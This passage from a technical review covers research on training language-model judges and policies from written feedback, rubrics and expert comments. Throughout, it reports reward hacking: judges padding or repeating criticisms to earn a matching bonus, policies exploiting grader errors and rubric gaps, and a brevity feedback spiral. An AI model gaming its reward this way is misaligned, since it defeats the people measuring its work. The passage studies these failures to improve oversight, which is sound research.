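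Standard reward models can't learn from such a comment as it stands. Researchers have either trained a different kind of reward model on comments or trained the policy on them directly.

### Right choices for wrong reasons

A generative reward model, or judge, is a language model that writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one. Developers usually train judges by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for naming the answer that people preferred. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that guesses earns the reward half the time.

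In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges reach the right verdict with a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which people explained their choices, and counted a critique as flawed if its main points did not match the human explanations. Flawed critiques accompanied 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter judge trained only on verdicts. Such mismatches between reasoning and result were extremely rare on mathematics problems, because a wrong method seldom leads to the right number.

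In one of the paper's examples, a judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It calls both factually correct and picks one for its better structure. The human reviewer preferred the same answer because the other one contained historical errors. Training on the verdict alone would give the judge full reward even though its critique missed those errors.

A judge's critique may be sound even if it doesn't match the human one, since the judge may identify a real fault that the reviewer left out. Wang and colleagues checked their measure against 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. The measure was right for 92% of them when Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching, and for 86% with GPT-5-mini, the cheaper model they used in training. When the same two models had to judge whether a critique was correct without seeing the human one, accuracy fell to 73% and 49%. The sample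 is small, but the results indicate that the human comments contained information the models could not supply themselves.

The new training reward pays extra for critiques that match:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and the critique matches} \\ 1 & \text{if only the verdict is right} \end{cases}$$

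Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. The judge's critique matches the human's if its F1 score is above 0.5. F1 combines precision, the share of the judge's points that the human also made, with recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made. Suppose the human made two points and the judge made three. If they have two points in common, F1 is 0.8 and the critique earns the bonus. If they have only one in common, F1 is 0.4 and it doesn't.

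This reward can be hacked too. An early version measured only recall, and the judge learned to write an excessive number of criticisms so that some would match. With F1, long training led the judge to repeat identical criticisms. The researchers then told the matching model to check for repetition first.

### Making a limited number of critiques go further

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 comparisons in the main experiment came with human critiques. To cover the rest, Wang and colleagues trained a second reward model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the question, the two answers and the judge's critique. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed had worked worse than using no critiques at all.

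A frozen MetaRM started out accurate but became less so as the judge's critiques changed during training. Updating it at every step kept it accurate. These updates are a form of online feedback that needs no further work from people, because each human critique is about a fixed pair of answers and can be reused to grade whatever the judge later writes about that pair. In a smaller experiment, an updated MetaRM with human critiques for half the data did about as well as training with human critiques for all of it.

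The benchmark gains were modest for a small judge. These are average accuracies over seven tests of whether a model picks the better answer:

| Reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RM-R1, an earlier 7-billion-parameter judge | 57.6% |
| New judge, 7 billion, without the critique bonus | 61.6% |
| New judge, 7 billion, with the critique bonus | 63.4% |
| Skywork, a conventional 8-billion-parameter reward model | 68.7% |

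The paper reports 64.8% for the new judge, but that figure leaves out one of the seven tests. With all seven included, critiques added about 1.9 points rather than the 3.2 implied by the reported figure, and a conventional reward model of similar size did better. The 32-billion-parameter judge reached 73.0%, ahead of a conventional model with 70 billion parameters and slightly behind GPT-5.

The benefit looked larger when the researchers trained one policy against the judge trained with critiques and another against the judge trained only on verdicts. Four language models compared the policies' answers and preferred the first policy's 52% of the time and the second's 39%, with the rest tied.

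Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, argue that a single bonus wastes most of what a comment contains. Their system instead learns to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading. A language model first turns each human critique into a list of key points. A rubric writer learns from these lists to predict, for any pair of answers, which points a good critique should cover. A verifier then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ as the numbers of each, the critique's score is

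$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

so an incorrect point costs twice as much as a missing one. Three matched points, one missing and one incorrect give 0.67.

The marks also help when all the judge's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict. Every attempt then gets zero reward, so the training algorithm can't favour one over another. EnGRICH shows the judge the rubric and the marks, but not the right verdict, and lets it try again. If the new attempt succeeds, it replaces one of the failures.

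Li and colleagues trained on 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 had human critiques, and used a slightly different set of seven tests:

| Training | Qwen3, 4 billion | Gemma 3, 12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Verdicts only | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

In this rerun, rewarding similarity to human critiques added almost nothing to training on verdicts. This casts doubt on the value of the simple similarity bonus, although the rerun used less data and different models, and methods often do worse when competitors run them. No independent group has yet tested EnGRICH's larger gain.

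The rubric writer also needs continued training. When the researchers froze it after its initial training on human critiques, Gemma's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below the result of training on verdicts alone. Continued training teaches the rubric writer about subjects that the human critiques didn't cover, such as mathematics, and keeps it from falling behind the judge. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

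### Training the policy on comments directly

The simplest way to avoid a reward model is to have a language model revise its answer in response to a comment, then train it on the revision. Scheurer and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, which Li and colleagues cite as an influence. In the coat example, the model would learn from a version of reply A with the right limit. This teaches the model what to write, but the revision by itself doesn't record what was wrong with the original answer.

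Another approach trains the model on faulty answers together with the comments on them. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) trained a model to produce each answer when given the prompt and a piece of feedback on that answer. Afterwards, they put the feedback they wanted, such as "nontoxic", in front of every prompt. Toxicity was 62% lower than with standard reinforcement learning. On summaries, the method performed as well as reinforcement learning while using 19,000 training prompts instead of 116,000.

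However, the researchers in those experiments produced the feedback by converting automatic scores into five set phrases, such as "slightly toxic" or "Excellent". These phrases worked better as labels than arbitrary symbols did, but when a language model wrote free-form comments on summaries instead, the trained model did no better than the one it started from.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, made free comments work, mostly on mathematics. In the offline stage, a 7-billion-parameter model answered each question eight times, GPT-5-nano commented on one correct and one incorrect answer, and the model learned to reproduce each answer given the question and the comment. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c|x,y)$ the probability that answer $y$ to question $x$ receives comment $c$, ideal training leads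 to

$$\pi(y|x,c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; p(c|x,y)$$

Suppose the original model answers correctly and concisely 10% of the time, and the comment "correct and concise" follows 80% of those answers but only 2% of the others. When someone asks the trained model for an answer that would earn this comment, it should answer correctly and concisely 82% of the time.

In the online stage, the model writes answers with a favourable comment in its prompt. GPT-5-nano then comments on each answer, and the model trains on the answer paired with this new comment instead of the favourable one. An answer that falls short therefore becomes a training example of whatever the new comment criticised.

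Offline training raised average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% from imitating correct answers. After the online stage, accuracy reached 38.7%, compared with 38.4% for reinforcement learning on numerical scores from GPT-5-nano. The two approaches also scored nearly the same on general reasoning, at 47.8% and 47.5%. The model had clearly learned what the comments meant, since on one test it scored 68.5% with a favourable comment in the prompt and 17.1% with a damning one.

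Luo and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the method as free of verifiers, scores and filtering. They used correctness to select the offline answers and GPT-5-nano's scores to decide which comments counted as favourable. In the comparison, they also gave reinforcement learning a language model's scores when they could have checked the answers exactly. Still, comments did as well as scores from the same source, which is notable.

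### What disappears with the score

The comment-trained policy has the same formula as the best policy under a KL penalty, with $\beta = 1$ and a reward of $\log p(c|x,y)$. Training without a reward model therefore still has an implicit reward, which moves the policy towards answers that the commenter would praise, including any that the commenter praises by mistake.

Luo and colleagues saw one such spiral. Some favourable comments praised brevity, so the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for brevity and shortened them further, until training became unstable. Removing comments about length solved the problem. They also found that GPT-5-nano gave their model lower scores than it gave a model trained on GPT-5-nano's scores, although the two models were about equally accurate. They took this as a sign that their model did less reward hacking.

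Without a separate reward model, a developer loses several ways to catch such problems. A developer who has one can test it on held-out comparisons, plot its scores against true reward, search for answers it overrates, or correct it and train a new policy. A policy trained on comments combines the user's wishes with the skill to carry them out, so the developer mostly has to judge it by what it writes. The 2018 plan had listed keeping the two separate as an advantage.

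### Comments on a robot's movements

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between feedback in words and feedback in numbers, using simulated robots and cars. The training data contained a few expert demonstrations and many imperfect ones. A program labelled every action with three phrases, which described the stage of the task, the quality of the action and the correction it needed. A small language model learned to predict these labels from the situation and the action. The policy then learned both to imitate the expert and to choose actions that the language model would label the same way as the expert's.

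In one control condition the researchers reduced each label to a single number. In another they kept its three parts as categories but dropped the wording. Averaged over eight tasks, the success rates were as follows:

| Training signal | Simple policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Expert actions only | 72% | 79% |
| With a number | 73% | 78% |
| With three categories | 74% | 79% |
| With the full wording | 79% | 83% |

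A diffusion policy produces an action by starting with a random one and gradually removing noise. For both the simple policy and the diffusion policy, reducing the comments to numbers removed nearly all their benefit. The advantage of full wording over categories was less consistent. With the simple policy, categories did slightly better than full wording at putting a lid on a box (82% against 80%) but much worse at hammering a nail (76% against 99%).

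A program, not a person, wrote these comments, using hand-made rules about details such as the distance to an object. When Yang and colleagues had the general-purpose model o4-mini write the labels for the lid task instead, the simple policy succeeded 55% of the time, no better than with correct labels shuffled at random. The hardest part to get right was how to fix the movement, which a number can't express. The model's corrections matched the program's in only 19% of cases.

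### Lessons that spread too far

A comment on one answer often implies a rule, and the model has to work out where it applies. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky et al., 2024) studied instructions such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." With existing methods, the better a model followed such an instruction, the more its behaviour changed where the instruction didn't apply.

Their method, C3PO, uses GPT-4 to turn the comment into training data. For an instruction to answer specific Python questions with code alone, GPT-4 writes questions to which it applies, such as how to implement a queue in Python, and near misses, such as which C++ libraries are good for trees. The researchers add unrelated questions from an existing dataset. The model answers them all and revises only the answers to which the comment applies. Training then minimises

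$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\text{applies}) + \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate}}(\text{unrelated}) + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imitate}}(\text{near miss})$$

The DPO term trains the model to prefer the revised answers to the original ones, and the other two terms train it to keep its original answers. This reduced overgeneralisation by 30%, while the model followed the comments about as well as when they were put in its prompt.

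GPT-4 determines where the comment applies, and the user never confirms it. If the shop's annotator had written only "the limit is 30 days", GPT-4 could easily have generated a question about a faulty coat and taught the model the wrong answer. Comments that state their exceptions avoid this, but people don't always think of the exceptions.

Later methods mostly narrow the scope of a comment instead. EnGRICH writes a new rubric for every pair of answers, and Luo and colleagues attach each comment to a single answer. Neither method is designed to learn a standing instruction like the one about emojis. Wang and colleagues raise a similar problem, warning that HelpSteer3's critiques may not transfer to regions or cultures with different preferences.

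### Vague comments, conflicting comments and the cost of good ones

Many real comments contain little information. Luo and colleagues give the examples "I'm so happy" and "I'm not sure, maybe try again?", which have no obvious score. To test the effect of such comments, they had GPT-5-nano imitate both casual users and professional reviewers. Training on the casual comments gave an average of 32.8% on the mathematics tests, compared with 35.3% for the professional ones in the same setup and 27.0% for the original model. However, imitated users may be more coherent than real ones, and the feedback had to be honest for the method to work.

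Disagreement between reviewers affects the two routes differently. If half the reviewers call reply B "clear" and the other half call it "curt", a reward model that gives each answer one score has to give B a score somewhere in between. A policy trained on the comments can learn both descriptions, because each reflects how some reviewers react, but someone then has to choose between them when deciding which comment to put in the prompt.

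Detailed critiques are expensive, so both critique-trained reward models learn from data in which only a minority of pairs have them. Li and colleagues tried 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 human critiques. Results improved steadily, and even 3,000 helped somewhat. But they kept the total number of comparisons fixed, as did Wang and colleagues when they tested the critique bonus, so these experiments don't show whether annotators' time is better spent on critiques or on a larger number of quick choices. Ye and Benton's 2026 study, covered in the next section, collected comments from experts in rounds while the policy trained.

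### Written criteria that a policy learns to satisfy

Developers can also write the criteria down in advance and have a language model, the grader, check answers against them. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, and $s_k$ is 1 when the grader considers it met and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking a mathematics answer against the known solution is a special case of a rubric, with only one criterion. For the coat, a rubric might give 5 points for stating the 30-day limit, 3 for mentioning faulty items and 2 for an apology. Reply B scores 0.5 and reply A scores 0.2. A reply that does all three but also invents a £10 handling fee scores 1.0, because no criterion penalises invented fees.

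In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the grader's errors from gaps in the rubric. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and others used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs considerably more. A panel of three leading models checked the results.

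Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the grader that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. Performance on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

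In 36% of its mistakes, the grader gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. In 35% it accepted something the answer never stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

Using a stronger grader didn't fix the gaps in the rubrics. Judges with the rubric preferred the policy trained with the stronger grader to the original model, but judges without the rubric preferred the original. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. All the judges were language models, so the preference for the original model isn't conclusive evidence that its answers were better.

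One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), leaves out a random part of the rubric at every step so that the policy never trains twice against the same criteria. Another, *RubricArmor* (2026), tries to repair defects in the rubric before training begins. Neither can add a criterion that nobody has thought of and no search has found. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a grader to study when a policy starts to exploit them.

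Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that does not require a panel. They measured how much less likely the policy was to write a given answer without the rubric in its prompt. In all four runs, this gap stopped narrowing within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The weaker grader's own scores kept rising to the end, so they did not indicate when to stop.

### Did language make unfamiliar inputs rare?

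The 2018 plan included the speculative hope that few situations would be unfamiliar to a reward model that represented them in language and had learned from enough ordinary text. A direct test would compare reward models on the same new situations with and without a description in words. None of these studies does this, but they contain some evidence for and against the idea.

The benefit of human critiques carried over to new material. The human critiques in Wang and colleagues' data came from a single dataset, yet rewarding similar critiques improved accuracy on all seven tests, including tests of creative writing and social media replies. Training MetaRM on data from the other sources as well made the results slightly worse.

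But drift was still a problem. Although its only input was ordinary language, MetaRM lost accuracy when it stayed fixed while the judge's critiques changed. Varied wording alone can also reduce performance. When Yang and colleagues rewrote their correct robot labels in a wordier, more human style, the simple policy's success on the lid task dropped from 80% to 68%.

The grading errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found point to a more basic weakness in the 2018 argument. Familiar inputs protect a reward model only if it judges them correctly. The weaker grader misjudged answers that met half of a criterion, even though its training data presumably included many similar paragraphs, and reinforcement learning made such answers more common. The stronger grader's lower and steadier error rate suggests that more capable language models will judge familiar text more accurately, provided that the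 policies trained against them don't improve just as fast.

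## Expert comments collected during training: the 2026 study by Ye and Benton

The human critiques behind judges such as EnGRICH all covered answers in a fixed dataset. A policy trained against such a judge soon writes answers unlike any that reviewers have commented on. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, May 2026) instead collects comments in rounds, each time on answers from the current policy. The study concerns work that experts can judge well, but only in small amounts because judging it takes time.

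Ye and Benton ran the same procedure on two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words on a given topic. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, read an AI alignment research proposal and wrote a plan for the best first experiment, which had to be feasible for one researcher in about a week.

A stronger language model took the place of the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of each answer, then decided on a score between 0 and 100. Under its instructions, stories had to be logically coherent, and they lost credit for clichés and explicit philosophical musings. For plans, a score of 50 meant the level of a median alignment researcher.

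The policy trained on scores from a proxy grader rather than the expert's. The proxy was a language model no stronger than the policy, and the researchers updated it with the expert's feedback. This setup is meant as a small-scale analogy for human experts who notice things that the available automatic graders miss.

### Training until the grader stops helping

The procedure repeats four steps:

1. The policy trains by reinforcement learning against the proxy grader's scores.
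2. The researchers check the policy's answers against the expert's scores, and stop training when these start to fall while the proxy reward still rises.
3. The expert comments on a fresh sample of the policy's answers.
4. The researchers update the grader with these comments, and the policy resumes training from where it stopped.

In the experiments, Ye and Benton mostly simplified the second step by updating the grader at fixed intervals, and found that the exact interval mattered little within a reasonable range. Fixed intervals are convenient because watching for a fall in expert reward also requires expert judgements.

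The saving comes from asking the expert to comment on only a small share of the stories. In each step of story training, the policy wrote eight stories for each of eight prompts, so 500 steps produced 32,000 stories. In the setting that used the expert least, the expert commented on 1,500 new stories over those 500 steps, or about one in 21. Training used no KL penalty.

Long rounds would also suit human experts better than the schedule in Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment, which needed new choices before every batch. An expert panel could spend a week on 1,500 stories and delay training only once per round. But if reading and criticising a story takes 15 minutes, the 3,000 comments needed before training starts would take 750 hours, and each later round would take another 375.

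### What "80% of the gap" means

Ye and Benton report results as the performance gap recovered. The gap is the difference in expert score between the policy before training and a policy trained directly on the expert's scores, which is the expensive option that the procedure tries to avoid. If $J$ is the average expert score, then

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{J_{\text{method}} - J_{\text{start}}}{J_{\text{expert-trained}} - J_{\text{start}}}$$

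For stories, the full gap is 39 points on the 100-point scale, so recovering 80% of it means a gain of about 31 points, and recovering 35% means a gain of about 14.

The researchers updated the grader either by changing its prompt to include examples of the expert's gradings or a rubric based on them, or by fine-tuning it on the expert's feedback. The baseline was the original grader, prompted to do the same job but never updated.

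| Grader | Gap recovered, stories | Expert samples | Gap recovered, plans | Expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | none | 39% | none |
| Updated by prompt | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Updated by fine-tuning, less data | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Updated by fine-tuning, more data | 100% | 3 times fewer | | |

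The number of expert samples is relative to training directly on the expert's scores.

Updating the prompt recovered 35% of the gap in both tasks, but this improved on the original grader only for stories, by about 27 percentage points, or roughly 10 points of expert score. For plans, the original grader recovered 39% of the gap without any expert samples. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to grade. Fine-tuning helped in both tasks and accounts for nearly all of the study's practical value.

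### Why rewriting the rubric soon stopped helping

To write a rubric, a language model compared the proxy grader's assessments of sample answers with the expert's, looked for what the proxy consistently missed, and wrote a new grading prompt with detailed criteria and weights. Only the relative order of answers mattered, because this kind of reinforcement learning compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

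The first rubric helped, but rewriting it in later rounds did not. A rubric has to compress hundreds of specific judgements into instructions that a weak grader can follow, and adding a criterion about coherence won't make a grader reliably detect incoherent plots if it couldn't already. With Haiku 4.5, over-optimisation was more sudden than with Qwen3-8B, and later updates of any kind, including fine-tuning, often did little to bring the grader closer to the expert.

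Changing the criteria during training can still be useful without expert feedback. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to write stories, with a frozen copy of the model as judge. Every 100 steps, they added a criterion and gave it half the total weight. Training against a fixed rubric levelled off within a few hundred steps, while their policy kept improving past 1,000, and people preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. But their judge also compared stories in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time, so the staged criteria may not explain the whole difference.

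### How much feedback fine-tuning needs

In the simplest form of fine-tuning, the grader learned to reproduce the expert's complete grading record: the critique, the reasoning about the score and the score itself. Ye and Benton tried three amounts of data for stories:

| Setting | Comments before training | New comments per round | Steps per round | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
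| Light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | about 80% |
| Ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | about 80% |

The ultra-light setting matched the light one with a third of the feedback, though its grader was trained with nine passes over the data instead of three. Both lighter settings fell short of the heavy one mainly because reinforcement learning became unstable in later rounds. The researchers kept the training settings the same across experiments for a fair comparison, and they think tuning them might prevent the instability. For plans, 3,000 initial comments and 1,500 per round were enough to recover the full gap.

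Ye and Benton estimate that the first batch needs between thousands and tens of thousands of samples. Fine-tuning the story grader on a small number of grading records lowered its agreement with the expert, and agreement rose above the starting level only with more data and repeated passes. A developer with 200 careful critiques from a human expert would have to put them in the prompt, where the gains were limited.

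### Comments without scores, and scores without comments

Experts may find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than to decide whether it deserves a score of 61 or 64. So Ye and Benton used context distillation to test whether the grader could learn from the comments alone.

An expert might write, for example, that a story's ending depends on a letter that burned in the opening scene. The researchers show the grader the story and this comment and have it write its own assessment and score. They discard any assessment in which the grader mentions having seen a comment, then fine-tune the grader to produce the remaining ones from the story alone, so that it learns to reach the same judgement without the comment. One comment can yield up to three training examples, because the grader can phrase its assessment in different ways.

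With the ultra-light amount of data, this recovered about 80% of the gap. Adding the expert's scores and deliberation to the comment made no measurable difference, and neither did training directly on the complete grading records.

The reverse test used a grader trained to predict only the expert's score, with the comments removed, on as much data as in the heavy setting. Each update brought the grader back into line with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps every time. With the same amount of data, the grader trained on complete records stayed useful much longer and led to full recovery. The comments-only grader also did well, with less than a sixth as much data as the scores-only grader.

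This is stronger evidence for comments than the judges in the previous section provided, since rewarding agreement with human critiques added at most a few points of accuracy there. However, the graders also differed in how they produced scores. The scores-only grader produced a number directly from the model's internal representation of the story, while the others wrote an assessment first. Writing out the reasons might make a grader harder to exploit even if it had learned only from scores. Separating the two effects would require a grader that writes assessments but is trained only on the expert's scores.

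### A finished grader and a new policy

The Atari experiments showed that a reward model can guide one agent well and then fail when a new agent trains on it from scratch. Ye and Benton ran a similar test with their fine-tuned story graders. They froze the grader from each round and trained a new policy against it, starting from the original Qwen3-8B.

Graders from all rounds agreed with the expert about equally well on stories written while the policy was still close to the original model. On stories written after several hundred steps of training, the graders from later rounds agreed with the expert better. The new policy recovered the full gap when trained with the grader from the second or third round, but not with the first-round grader, which had seen only stories by the original model.

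A test on the starting policy's stories would therefore not have shown which grader was best. The successful graders had learned from stories by a partly trained policy, which also supports the case for fresh answers. In contrast to the failures in Atari, these graders worked without further updates. One reason may be that each new policy started from the same model as the original and probably wrote similar stories during training. A more capable replacement policy, as proposed in the 2018 plan, would be a harder test.

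The policies in the main experiments also resumed training from where they had stopped. This design failed in Wolf and colleagues' simulations, where the policies had already over-optimised badly before the first update. Updating the grader near the peak may leave the policy with enough variety to benefit from the correction, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

### A correlation as a warning sign

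Developers would like to know whether a grader is good enough before they train against it, and when it has stopped being good enough. Ye and Benton propose to measure how well its judgements agree with the expert's on the current policy's answers. An answer's advantage, $A$, is its score minus the average score of the answers to the same prompt. One small step of reinforcement learning against the proxy grader changes the probability of an answer by roughly

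$$\Delta\pi(y|x) \approx \eta\, \pi(y|x)\, A_{\text{proxy}}(x,y)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Multiplying these changes by the expert's rewards and adding them up gives the change in expert reward:

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{proxy}}\big]$$

The expert reward should therefore rise as long as the two advantages tend to have the same sign. Dividing their product by the spread of each within a prompt, then averaging over prompts, gives a correlation between −1 and 1.

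In the invented email assistant, one can calculate this correlation exactly. It is 0.73 under the reference policy, even though the reward model overrates the leaked file, because leaks are rare and its other two scores are right. As $\beta$ decreases, the correlation reaches zero at $\beta \approx 1.1$, the same value at which true reward peaks, then falls to −0.10 at $\beta = 1$ and −0.82 at $\beta = 0.5$. In this idealised setting, the covariance between predicted and true reward equals the rate at which true reward changes as the KL penalty loosens, so a developer who could measure the covariance perfectly would know when to stop loosening the penalty.

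The correlation declines because, as the policy exploits the grader's errors more, those errors account for more of the difference in proxy score between its answers. In Ye and Benton's experiments, too, the correlation fell during training, and it tended to fall faster when the grader was easier to over-optimise. With the scores-only grader, it recovered sharply after each update but disappeared again within a few hundred steps.

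However, the expert reward fell in some later rounds even though the correlation was still positive. Forecasts based on the first-order formula were usually too optimistic and mostly predicted gains even when the expert reward was falling. Around step 560 of one run, a version of the forecast calculated from the model's gradients did predict a fall, but the actual fall was much larger.

The formula assumes that training adjusts each answer's probability separately and in small steps, but in a neural network, making one story more likely also changes the probabilities of many others. Ye and Benton suggest, as a further reason, that losses can be much more abrupt than gains. A policy that drifts into incoherence, invented facts or excessive length can lose a lot of expert reward at once, and the answers sampled just before may show little sign of it.

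Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, tested a closely related forecast more strictly, fixing their predictions before training and using two stronger reward models as the true reward. They predicted how much proxy reward would exceed true reward after they edited the proxy reward model. For six edits, the forecast ranking closely matched the observed one over steps 20 to 30, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the observed ranking had largely reversed, and the correlation was −0.77. When the team instead replaced the reward model with one of three better ones, the predicted order still held at step 200.

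A single measurement of the correlation is therefore informative about the next few dozen steps but unreliable over hundreds, unless the change to the reward model is a straightforward improvement. Developers need to repeat the measurement, which is expensive. Ye and Benton found that measuring the correlation cleanly takes on the order of 1,000 samples, close to the 1,500 new comments per round in their cheapest setting. If the expert also gives scores, developers can use the same batch for both purposes, first measuring agreement on it and then training the grader with it.

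Graders that predict measurable results lose accuracy in the same way. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to propose changes to how language models are built and trained. A frozen language model predicted how much each proposal would help, using records of real experiments in its prompt. When these records stayed fixed, the grader's rankings eventually became worse than random as the policy changed. Running some of the current policy's top-rated proposals and adding the measured results to the prompt largely preserved the grader's accuracy. Updating the prompt was enough here, perhaps because results of comparable experiments are easier to apply than a critic's taste.

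### Which answers the expert should see

Ye and Benton also tried to get more from each comment by choosing which answers the expert would see. They selected answers on which the grader was uncertain or on which gradings disagreed. Neither rule did better than random selection, even though choosing queries by uncertainty had helped in the DeepMind experiment. One possible explanation is that the grader learns something from a critique of almost any story, while a choice between two nearly identical answers can be uninformative. Another is that a large ensemble built to estimate uncertainty may do so better than a single grader.

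In a different experiment, *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) also found little advantage in targeting. The experiment used two stronger reward models to check some of a policy's answers during training. Their score replaced the proxy reward for each checked answer, with a penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer by a wide margin. Targeted checks went to answers that the proxy scored much higher than a second, unrelated proxy did.

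Random and targeted selection raised the policy's win rate by almost the same amount per thousand checks, between 0.26 and 0.28 percentage points. As the policy changed, the two proxies disagreed more often, and the share of answers checked under targeted selection rose from the planned 5% to 8.2%.

How often answers were checked made a clearer difference. Checking 20% of answers with a mild penalty led to a win rate of 71.4% against the policy from before reinforcement learning, compared with 67.2% for checking 2% with a penalty ten times as large and 66.6% for no checks. Part of this advantage could come from the larger number of accurate scores that frequent checks add to training. The checks corrected individual rewards but did not change the reward model, so these results are only indirect evidence about when to collect comments.

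### A language model in the expert's place

Nobody appears to have repeated Ye and Benton's experiment yet. The original evidence is limited to two tasks and two pairs of policy and expert, with only one or two runs per method. Runs on the same data with different random seeds varied noticeably, though less than the methods differed from one another. The gap between 35% and 80% is probably reliable, but small differences between methods are not.

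The study also measured average quality and did not look for rare harms. If an expert reads 1,500 answers and finds nothing dangerous, the 3/n rule excludes only failure rates above about 1 in 500. The correlation can be even more misleading, since in the email example it would be perfect in any test whose samples contained no leak. Comments might help once a failure appears, because an expert who sees one leaked file can describe the whole category of failure.

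The greatest uncertainty is whether the results would hold with human experts. Claude Opus, which served as the expert, applied one set of instructions throughout and did not tire as people do. In the planning task, the grader also came from the same family of models as the expert, which may have made the expert's judgements easier to learn. The upper end of the gap was set by a policy trained directly on Opus's scores. That policy may have learned to exploit errors in the scores, in which case recovering 100% of the gap would include gains from exploiting those errors.

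Benton's later work gives reason to doubt the expert model's judgement in one of the two fields. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate proposals written by a language model, and built a test from 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored clearly higher. The researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77% of these pairs. Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with the researchers on 60%, and almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

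Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of them. If these belong to the same 92 pairs, it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same prompt. Eighteen pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but Ye and Benton's reinforcement learning uses only comparisons within a prompt. Their planning task was different, since it required a first experiment on a proposal that a human expert had written. Even so, experienced researchers might not choose a plan that Opus 4.5 scores highly.

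Human experts would introduce another problem, because they often disagree. The researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed them in pairs, counting only the ratings in which they were strongly confident. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Comments as reliable as the ratings made after discussion would take several times as much expert time as a single reading, and the savings that Ye and Benton report don't account for this extra time.
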